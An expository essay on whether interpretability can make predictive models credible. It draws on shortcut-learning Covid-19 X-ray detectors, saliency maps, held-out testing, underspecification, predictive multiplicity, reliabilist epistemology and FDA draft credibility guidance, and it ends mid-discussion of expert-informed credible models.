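# Whether Interpretability Can Make a Predictive Model Credible, and What Credibility Requires

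## The question, and the terms it needs

A predictive model is a procedure, usually learned from data, that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction about it, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. Many of the most accurate models are deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple calculations, and even the people who build them often cannot tell what those calculations detect. Some researchers hold that nobody should rely on such a model until an explanation shows how it works. Others think a good record of correct predictions is enough, just as people can rely on a thermometer without knowing the physics behind it.

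### The Covid-19 detectors

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors to find out what they had learned. Like the earlier papers, they combined two collections of images. The Covid-positive images came from an online repository of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from a repository of 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. Every systematic difference between the collections therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, so a network could score well by telling the collections apart, without detecting any sign of disease.

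The detectors did very well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the original ones produced a similar fall, although the researchers had expected images from a single region to offer fewer false cues. They also checked other explanations, but simpler models did no better, and counting an image as positive only where a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 did not help.

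They then made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the letters that label the left and right sides of the body, arrows left over from published figures, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. To confirm that the letters mattered, the researchers swapped the letter on one positive X-ray with the letter on a negative one. The detector's odds of Covid-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's odds more than the letter swap had, and only four raised the negative patient's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to sit in the positive collection, raised the odds roughly 700-fold.

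Other researchers found the same problem in published detectors. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions (2021)* reports that performance dropped steeply on external images, and that a clinical review of 500 saliency maps found frequent emphasis on bone and soft tissue.

The outside test was enough, without the explanation, to keep the detectors out of a Valencian hospital. But it could not show why their performance fell, and passing it would have been weaker evidence of reliability than it seemed. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can detect a patient's sex in X-rays from both sources. If men are more likely than women to have Covid-19 in both sources, a detector that responds to sex will beat chance in both. They therefore concluded that hospitals should require explanation methods before deploying such a model.

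The saliency maps suggested features the model might be relying on, but it took the edited images to confirm one. Looking at a few maps was not enough either. In an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek warned that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. A map beside a single prediction may be worth very little. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether a map's concentration on the chest helped to identify wrong decisions, beyond what could be learned from the model's own confidence. The study trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and examined 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per network across that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1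 for perfect detection, the maps added at most 0.011. The study tested only one summary of the maps and no human readers, so a radiologist might get more out of them, but wrong positive calls usually came with maps as anatomically sensible as those of correct ones.

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, finds three reasons to distrust the Covid-19 detector: it does poorly in a new setting, its maps point to irrelevant features, and it relies on a false cue. He adds that anyone who judges a model only by how often it is right will treat the maps and the false cue as, at most, signs of poor performance. Testing and explanation both seem to have succeeded in this case, but people disagree about what the explanation contributed. The explanation also helped to discredit a model, and it is harder to say whether one can show that a model deserves reliance.

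### Training, testing and shortcuts

Most models in this debate are trained by supervised learning. Researchers collect cases with known answers (labels), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (parameters) until its outputs closely match the labels. A model might do this by memorising the cases, so researchers set some aside before training and score the model on these held-out cases. A common score for a yes-or-no detector is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

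Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so a good score on them supports a conclusion about further cases from that source. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train and test a model and the cases it is later used on. It is still a problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* reports strong scores on cases from the training source and significant drops on cases from other sources, for every network design and dataset it covers. Shift can also harm some aspects of performance more than others. One of Chapagai and colleagues' networks still ranked Stanford's patients well for oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, but the cut-off chosen at the training hospital no longer suited them, and the share of true cases flagged fell from 42 per cent to under 1 per cent.

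A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on these pictures might label every orange object a basketball, and it would still score well on held-out pictures, because basketballs are the only orange objects in those too.

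Some shortcuts are much harder to see than a letter in a corner. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of Covid-19 X-rays, differed in contrast and sharpness. A model trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out images but 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside collections. They trained another model on the records of one American health system, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. Its AUC was only 0.78 on held-out images from that system, but 0.75 to 0.79 on the same outside collections. Anyone choosing between the two models by held-out score would have chosen the one that did worse on outside images.

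Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so a saliency map cannot mark it at a particular location. This fits a result from Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, who used experts' outlines of the important features to steer networks during training. The steering improved predictions under distribution shift, but the improvement did not closely track how far the maps had moved towards the outlines. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of a model's failure on data from elsewhere may not always have a location in the image.

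### Models people can read, and models that need explaining

A model is opaque when its users cannot survey or check its relevant workings. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) take one sense of the word from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a computation opaque when it has too many steps for a person to follow in reasonable time. Neural networks are opaque in this sense and in a broader one, because even scientists who know every parameter cannot easily match the activity inside the network to features they recognise in the data.

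A simple enough model avoids the problem. Here is an invented score for the risk that a patient will return to hospital within a month:

score = 1 × (decades of age above 50) + 2 × (admissions in the past year) + 3 × (1 with heart failure, 0 without)

A 70-year-old with two recent admissions and heart failure scores 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the hospital follows up everyone who scores 8 or more, this patient gets a follow-up. A nurse can see that the admissions added the most points, and that with one fewer admission the patient would have scored 7 and not had a follow-up. The same weights apply to every patient, so the nurse can see the whole model.

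Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. He points out that a linear model with very many features is not simulatable, and may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A person can also read a weight without learning about the world. In his example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

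Now suppose that a neural network takes the same three facts and returns a risk of 55 per cent for the same patient. Nobody can follow its calculations, so the hospital turns to a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A feature attribution is one common form. It divides a prediction among the input features, often by comparison with a reference case. Let the reference be a 50-year-old with no admissions and no heart failure, for whom the network returns 10 per cent. By querying the network on patients in between, the hospital learns that:

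- raising the age to 70 always adds 5 points;
- the two admissions alone add 10;
- heart failure alone adds 10;
- the admissions and heart failure together add 40.

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages each feature's effect over every possible order of adding the features. The admissions add 10 points if they come before heart failure and 30 if they come after it, so their share is 20. Heart failure gets 20 by the same reasoning, and age gets 5. The shares sum to the 45 points that separate the two patients.

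The result resembles the breakdown of the linear score, but it holds only for this patient and this reference case, and it hides how the two conditions combine. Without heart failure, the patient's risk according to the network would be 25 per cent, which is 30 points lower, but a doctor might infer from the result that it would be only 20 points lower. LIME, another common method, queries the model on many altered copies of a case and fits a small linear model to the outputs, so the fitted model is an approximation that can be trusted only near that case. Methods and reference cases vary, and Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, observe that a prediction almost never has a unique explanation. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, which a reader cannot judge just by looking at a bar chart.

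Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue instead that a neural network already has an explanation, however long and complicated, and that its complexity only prevents us from understanding it. They define interpreting as turning an existing explanation into one that is easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction between explaining and interpreting stipulative, since computer scientists who want to interpret a model do not usually start with an explanation. Either way, the attribution above is easier to understand than the network because it leaves things out.

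### What people want from interpretability

Lipton mainly objects that researchers call models interpretable without settling what interpretability is for. He finds at least five aims in the literature. Scientists may hope that a model's associations will suggest causes they can test. Doctors may want information alongside a prediction, such as similar past cases. Fairness is another aim, since an accuracy score gives little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race.

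Another aim is to learn whether a model will transfer to new conditions. Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients might lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

Trust is the remaining aim, and Lipton finds that it too has several meanings. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. If it means feeling at ease with a model, understanding the model might help without improving its performance. Trust might also mean confidence that the model will meet the real objective in real conditions, which a score on held-out data can fail to measure. Or it might mean willingness to hand over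 control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only on cases that people also get wrong, handing over control does little harm.

Four terms help to distinguish these. Reliability is a model's tendency to give correct predictions over a stated range of cases. Justification is a person's entitlement to believe a prediction, given how they formed the belief or what reasons they have. Knowledge also requires that the prediction be right for the right reasons and not by luck. A model or prediction is credible when the evidence warrants relying on it for a stated use, though there are competing definitions of credibility.

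New information can also weaken or remove a person's justification for a belief. Philosophers call such information a defeater. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has Covid-19 because a detector with an excellent test record returned a positive result. A negative laboratory test would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the belief is false. The discovery that the detector responds to the letter in the corner of the X-ray would be an undercutting defeater, because it would leave the doctor with much less reason to believe that the patient has Covid-19, even though the patient may well have it.

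## Reliability: what a record of correct predictions shows

Reliability is relative to a range of cases. The Covid-19 detectors were reliable on X-rays like those in the collections they were trained on but unreliable on X-rays from Valencia. Philosophers who tie justification to reliability use the word in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), they call a process reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. They may count only the beliefs it produces in the actual world or also those it would produce in other possible situations. They leave the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half.

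Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know how it will perform on future cases. Inferring this from its results on held-out cases requires an assumption about the future cases.

### Ranking and calibration

A count of right and wrong answers can miss errors in a model's probabilities. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that among patients given a 10 per cent risk, about 10 in 100 turn out to have the disease. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, which is separate from calibration. Halving every risk that a calibrated model returned would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but 20 per cent of the patients with a stated risk of 10 per cent would have the disease. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5.

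Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models to detect deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. All five used the same six facts about 6,087 patients, 19 per cent of whom had a clot, and their AUCs ran from 0.81 to 0.84. Doctors want to miss very few clots, so the study counted any risk above 2 per cent as a positive result. Three of the models had the same AUC, 0.84, but they did very different things at that cut-off:

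- An ordinary logistic regression caught 98 per cent of the clots and cleared 31 per cent of the patients without one.
- A modified version of the regression flagged everybody.
- A neural network cleared 75 per cent of the patients without a clot, but missed 18 per cent of the clots.

The study describes the neural network as well calibrated across the range, but its figures imply that about 5 per cent of the patients whom the network put below the 2 per cent threshold had a clot. Calibration can look good overall but be poor at the threshold used to make the decision.

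### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 held-out cases right. Its accuracy on the sample is 95 per cent, and the usual formula gives the uncertainty:

0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.95 ± 0.0135

The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 93.6 to 96.4 per cent. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

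The interval applies to future cases only if they come from the same population as the test cases, and the formula also requires the test cases to be independent of one another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a kind of contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Aggregate performance can hide failures on a small group. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 patients have a rare condition and the model is wrong about all of them. They account for 20 of its 50 errors, and it is right about 950 of the other 980 patients, or 96.9 per cent. The overall score and the interval are the same as before. If a specialist clinic adopts the model unchanged and one in five of its patients has the condition, accuracy there will be about 78 per cent.

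Scoring the group separately would expose this failure, but small groups give weak evidence. A model with a true error rate of 14 per cent in the group would still get all 20 patients right about one time in twenty. The testers might need 1,000 patients with the condition to get an interval as narrow as the overall one. Since only 2 per cent of the population has the condition, they would have to test 50,000 people to find that many. They would also have to think of checking the group in the first place.

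### Underspecification

A training pipeline is the procedure that turns data into a finished model. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if, even with the same data and design, it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out cases. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other kinds of cases. Their held-out scores are about the same, so arbitrary details of the training determine which model the developer gets.

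Some failures occur because a defect improves the model's score. Doctors had drawn in surgical ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs came to rely on the ink. Because the ink reflects the doctor's judgement, a model needs it to get the best possible score, so every training run should produce the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, a model without the defect may score just as well, but the developer may still end up with one that has it.

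D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example from epidemiology. A standard model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everybody is susceptible, so S is close to N and the equation becomes

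dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the length of the illness in days. Only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. For example, using invented values, an illness with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both fit the early counts equally well, but the ten-day illness will peak with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once, and the two-day illness with under 5 per cent. In the researchers' simulation, the pair of values the fitting algorithm returned depended on its starting guess for D, and the resulting forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude. This happened even though the equations were exactly right, since the researchers had used them to generate the data. In practice, epidemiologists narrow the possibilities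 with outside information, such as how long patients carry the virus.

Nobody can write down the alternatives for a large neural network in this way. The researchers instead trained each network several times and changed only small details, usually just the random seed. This is the number that starts the computer's random choices, such as the initial values of the parameters. They confirmed that the copies had similar held-out scores and then gave them stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary score does not cover. They used three kinds:

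- A stratified test compares performance across groups within the test set, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test uses cases that differ from the training cases in a known way, such as photographs from a new camera.
- A contrastive test alters individual inputs and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Swapping the letters on the Covid-19 X-rays was a test of this kind.

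If the copies vary much more on a stress test than on the ordinary test, the pipeline has probably left that behaviour unsettled.

One experiment compared ten networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 photographs in the standard test. Small samples produce more scatter by chance, but the difference remained in a test that allowed for this (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the new one.

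The evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Ten networks had similar overall accuracy but varied more within some skin types. The variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03) for one type, which had 798 images, but not for the other three tested. One such result in four tests is weak evidence, and the researchers call it exploratory.

The effect was much larger with ordinary photographs. Fifty copies of a common image classifier averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on a standard benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the original images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

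Another experiment tested models that predicted acute kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. Fifteen models with similar scores did worse, by different amounts, when the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions at different points in the records. In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out cases, so a model could score well without relying on it.

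D'Amour and colleagues call a model credible if it can be trusted in practice, and they conclude that developers must test explicitly for whatever behaviour a use requires. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a later summary for general readers, adds that held-out testing alone is not enough for medical applications. Stress tests can provide the missing evidence without anyone looking inside the model, but only where someone knows what to test. Success on one stress test was often a poor predictor of success on another, so a model that passes several may still fail the next.

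### Equal scores and different patients

Models with similar scores can also disagree about individual cases even when the kind of data stays the same. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each of five sets of medical images. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. By a test based on confidence intervals, all but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable from the best copy of the same design on the same images. Yet the share of cases in which the diagnosis depended on the choice of copy ranged from 1.2 per cent, for one design on blood cells, to 50 per cent, for another on breast ultrasound.

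The higher figure needs some care because the breast ultrasound test had only 156 images, so an error rate of 17 per cent would have counted as indistinguishable from the best copy's 7.1 per cent. A case also counted as unstable if just one of the 50 copies disagreed with the rest. A stricter test, which compares two models image by image, found many more differences. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12 per cent of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best. Still, every combination of design and images had some copies that were indistinguishable from the best one on this test.

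In the thrombosis study, five models built with different methods gave different estimates of one patient's risk. The two regressions gave 2.8 and 1.1 per cent, the neural network 1.2 per cent, and the other two models 10 per cent and zero. With a cut-off of 2 per cent, the choice of method would decide whether the patient went for further tests. *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* reports similar differences between models' predictions for hospital patients with Covid-19 in Brazil, and finds that models with similar AUCs also performed unevenly across groups of patients. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions varied between models most near the decision boundary and disproportionately for people from minority groups.

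If each of 50 models is right 95 per cent of the time, the hospital will get 95 per cent accuracy whichever it picks, even if the models disagree about some patients. But the hospital can tell a patient less if the models disagree about them. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that such models cannot make a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are overall. They read the European Union's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. They suggest that providers search for other models of similar accuracy and tell the system's users where the predictions conflict.

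Disagreement among copies of a model is stronger evidence against a prediction than agreement is for it. Lockfisch and colleagues combined up to ten copies and gave a prediction only when all of them agreed. These predictions were more often right, and in most cases they depended less on the choice of copies, but more patients needed a doctor's decision. On chest X-rays, the copies also agreed on some wrong answers, and comparing them could not reveal those errors.

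### Which cases should count

Reliability is hard to define for a prediction about one patient. The patient's case happens only once, so a success rate has to come from other cases in the same group, and the patient belongs to many groups, such as people at this hospital, women over 70, and people photographed with the new camera. The model may have a different success rate for each group.

Philosophers call this the generality problem. In an example from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and concludes that there is one near his home. The process behind his belief could be described as perception, vision, or the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Each may have a different success rate, and picking one seems arbitrary.

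The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Jack Lyons draws on psychology and holds that two beliefs come from the same kind of process if the same mental steps produced them under the same relevant conditions, such as lighting. Erik Olsson appeals to common sense, since people asked how Smith formed his belief would probably say "vision". Juan Comesaña answers that rival theories face much the same problem, because they too must explain what it is to base a belief on particular evidence. Alvin Goldman doubts that reliabilists need a unique description of the process. Someone who watches a basketball player sink 80 per cent of her shots can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to specify it.

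Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, applies the problem to people who simply believe what an AI system tells them. Almost any image classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs, many of which are meaningless static. Classifiers can also fail on realistic pictures. In one experiment he cites, a classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions but got 97 per cent of possible poses wrong, and labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Reliability can also change over time. Models that had predicted demand for products well became highly inaccurate when the pandemic changed what people bought. Buijsman still thinks such systems can give people justified beliefs within a narrower range.

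Under theories that define processes by the user's psychology, "believing the classifier" can't be narrowed to "believing the classifier about upright vehicles", because the user does the same thing whatever the picture shows. Dividing the process by every factor that affects accuracy makes it too narrow. Someone who multiplies two numbers by adding them will get 2 × 2 right, and "adding when both numbers are 2" is a perfectly reliable process. With enough subdivision, a belief comes from a reliable process exactly when it is true.

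Buijsman therefore keeps the process broad but limits the cases used to measure its reliability. These cases should have similar content, so if the output is "hammer", they should include other pictures the model labels as hammers and pictures of hammers it misses. Their inputs should also differ from the actual input only in modest and plausible ways, and the model's success on them must not be an accident. He considers software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph with about 99 per cent accuracy for white men and 65.3 per cent for the group on which it did worst. On his account, a user could be justified in believing the output about a white man but not about someone from the other group.

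This fits the practice of scoring groups separately, but it depends heavily on what counts as similar. Buijsman says that the range must be reasonably large but not too large, and that nobody may choose it by looking at where the model succeeds. He gives no rule for its size and leaves the account of non-accidental success to future work. People and networks may also respond to different similarities. A doctor might regard photographs of one retina from two cameras as almost the same, but networks that had performed similarly in testing performed differently when the camera changed. People who deploy a model can avoid much of the dispute by stating the intended range in advance and testing on a fair sample from it, though they will still have to decide which groups within the range to score separately.

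### Rare and serious errors

An accuracy score counts every error equally. Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that this makes it a poor basis for knowledge. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) sets out his argument and replies to it. An error may be too rare to affect an algorithm's success rate and yet so egregious that people should stop regarding the algorithm as reliable. For example, a face recognition system with an excellent record might place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Durán also gives the real example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight because its navigation software tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly.

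Giving worse errors more weight, as medicine already does, easily answers part of the objection. A cut-off of 2 per cent for thrombosis makes sense if missing a clot is about 49 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, since 98 divided by 2 is 49. But weighting does not help if the error is too rare to appear in the test. A model that makes grave errors in 3 cases out of 1,000 has about a one in twenty chance of making none in a test of 1,000 cases. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 300,000 cases without a grave error.

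Durán responds to the challenge by proposing conditions under which people may keep treating an algorithm as reliable. A random error, such as a temporary fault in a calculation, need not count against the algorithm. He suggests checking whether an error was random by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic.

How users should respond to a systematic error depends on what was wrong with the evidence that the system was reliable. If a face recognition system fails because people have started wearing masks, users should suspend their judgement that it is reliable until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. Sometimes the evidence was of the wrong kind. Researchers claimed about 95 per cent accuracy for a network that identified criminals from their faces, but no theory of crime supported the network, and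 users should give up such evidence when a better standard becomes available. Evidence may also be missing. An American system wrongly flagged a woman for misusing prescription drugs because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán relies on checks and debate among doctors and scientists to catch errors like this.

The rerun test will seldom excuse a predictive model. A trained network with fixed parameters normally returns the same output for the same input, so most of its grave errors will recur. Retraining it with a new seed might remove an error, but that would only show that the hospital could have had a better model. Durán's other conditions are more persuasive, but they draw on background theory, conditions of use and outside scrutiny. His theory, computational reliabilism, counts these as evidence of reliability alongside accuracy. By relying on them, Durán concedes much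 of Humphreys's point that the frequency of correct outputs is not enough. He is more convincing when he denies that one grave error must always end people's reliance on an algorithm. Every method makes mistakes, and a standard that no method can meet does not help people choose between them. He grants that his conditions probably do not cover every case.

### How far testing can go without an explanation

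A good test record can be enough reason to rely on a model without knowing how it works. It is good evidence for a hospital that sees patients like those in the test, uses the same cameras and can tolerate the measured rate of errors, including the worst errors the test was large enough to detect. If the hospital keeps comparing predictions with confirmed diagnoses, it has a good chance of noticing when the test score no longer applies. The record is evidence only about the model that was tested, so a developer who retrains the network, even on the same data, needs to test it again.

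A hospital with a new camera could also test the model without an explanation, by measuring its performance on several hundred of the camera's photographs with known diagnoses. But the hospital would first have to suspect that the camera might affect the model's performance, and a high score on the old cameras would give it no reason to. Doctors and engineers can often guess which changes are risky from what they know about the disease and the data. A correct account of what the model responds to could point them to risks they would not have guessed.

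## Credibility: what the competing definitions demand

Researchers and regulators define credibility in at least four ways. Some definitions apply to a model in one particular use, and others to a model in general or to a single prediction. They also require different kinds of evidence, and only one of these four requires interpretability.

### Evidence for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines credibility as trust, established by collecting evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. The guidance covers AI models that companies use to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs.

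The FDA took its main concepts from a 2018 standard by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which defines credibility in almost the same way. ASME wrote the standard for physics-based models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stresses in an artificial hip. Engineers have independent reasons to believe the equations in these models, but nobody has comparable reasons to believe the parameters of a neural network. Much of the evidence the FDA asks for concerns the data used to fit those parameters.

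The definition is nearly circular on its own, because the FDA describes credibility evidence as any evidence that could support the credibility of a model's output. It gets its content from a procedure for deciding what evidence, and how much of it, each use of the model needs.

That procedure depends on model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer, compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the results of a wrong answer could be, and the FDA recommends considering both the severity and the probability of the harm. The same model can therefore have a different model risk when it is used for a different purpose.

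The draft illustrates this with two invented cases. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants a model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory results and other facts recorded before the dose, so that low-risk participants can go home. Model risk is high because the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high. Nothing else decides who goes home, and a high-risk participant who went home might have the reaction without proper treatment.

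In the other case, a model uses photographs of vials to check whether each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. The wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and model risk is medium.

The FDA gives no low-risk example, but the reaction model could have a low-risk use. Suppose every participant stays in hospital for 24 hours, and the company uses the predictions only to help choose whom to interview about mild after-effects such as headaches. Nurses' notes also guide the choice, and a bad choice costs only some detail in a minor part of the trial report. The same model could then have at least three levels of risk:

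| Use of the reaction model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone decides who goes home | High | High | High |
| A doctor also examines and tests every participant before deciding who goes home | Low | High | Medium |
| It helps to choose whom to interview about headaches | Low | Low | Low |

Adding the doctor lowers the model's influence, provided the doctor does not simply defer to it. The consequence rating stays the same because the FDA assesses how much a wrong answer would matter, regardless of how the company uses the model to reach it.

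The full procedure has seven steps:

1. State the question, such as which participants can safely go home after a dose.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model predicts, how the company will use its output and what other evidence will contribute.
3. Assess model risk.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, by describing the model, its data and its training, and by setting out how to test it.
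5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The first three steps determine how demanding the fourth should be. The FDA may request minimal information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may request everything on a long list, and more. The list includes how the company collected and labelled its training data and why those data suit the use. The test data should be independent of the training data, for example from another trial or health system, and every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should test how well the two perform together.

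Suppose 40 participants in an independent test had the dangerous reaction, and the model had rated all of them high risk. That is probably more than enough evidence for choosing whom to interview. It may be too little for sending people home, because a model that misses several per cent of reactions could still catch all 40. The draft sets no numerical standard, so the company and the agency have to judge how much evidence is enough, preferably by discussing the plan before the company carries it out.

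If the evidence falls short, the company can gather more data, test more rigorously, change its modelling approach, add safeguards, or revise or abandon the proposed use. It can also bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. The same model with the same test record can therefore be credible for choosing interviewees but not for sending participants home. A company can also sometimes make a model credible without changing it.

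A model can also lose its credibility. For models that stay in use, such as those in a drug factory, the FDA recommends monitoring performance and repeating parts of the assessment when a change in the model or its inputs affects the results.

The FDA acknowledges that it can be difficult to understand how AI models reach their conclusions. It therefore asks for what it calls methodological transparency, a detailed account of how the company developed the model. The account should cover the model's inputs, outputs, type, parameters and features, how the company selected the features, and why it chose this approach. A company could supply all of this for a neural network with millions of parameters and still not know why the network rated a particular participant as low risk.

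The 2025 draft does not endorse a specific technique, and it does not recommend using an interpretable model or providing post hoc explanations of individual predictions. An explanation could count as evidence if it supported the credibility of the output, but a company could follow the recommendations without one. When the risk is higher, the draft recommends more documentation and testing. It does not recommend more explainability, although Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, interprets the agency's documents as expecting it.

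These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA has not finalised them. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which lists publications up to January 2026, still presents the document as a draft. Henderson reports that it was still pending more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025. Companies have used AI without waiting for a final version. The FDA says its drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

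### Agreement with expert knowledge

A model can be easy to read and still give reasons an expert would reject. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Learning Credible Models* that interpretability does not imply credibility. Their informal definition requires a credible model to be interpretable, to give reasons that agree at least partly with well-established knowledge, and to predict as well as other models. They admit that any definition of credibility is subjective and offer theirs as a first attempt.

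The problem they want to solve arises when features are correlated. Suppose a hospital records whether each patient is taking antibiotics, which doctors know can lead to a gut infection, and whether the pharmacy has sent the patient a box with a blue lid. If the pharmacy uses blue lids for antibiotics and nothing else, the two features always match. A linear model with a weight of 2 on antibiotics and 0 on blue lids then makes the same predictions as a model with weights of 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. The training data give no reason to prefer any of the three, which makes this a small case of underspecification.

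To narrow the choice, developers often train the model to minimise its error on the training cases plus a penalty that grows with the weights. A common penalty, the LASSO, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. It tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter model that is easier to read. But the LASSO penalty is 2 for all three models of the infection, so it does not favour antibiotics over blue lids, and the developer may get a short, readable model that attributes the infection to the packaging.

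Wang and colleagues ask experts to list the features they know to be important. Their formal definition covers only linear models and has two conditions:

- **Structure.** Within a group of correlated features that help to predict the outcome, the model gives weight to the listed features and sets most of the other weights to zero.
- **Performance.** The model predicts about as well as models trained with other penalties.

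A credible model should discard a feature that does not help to predict the outcome, even if the experts listed it.

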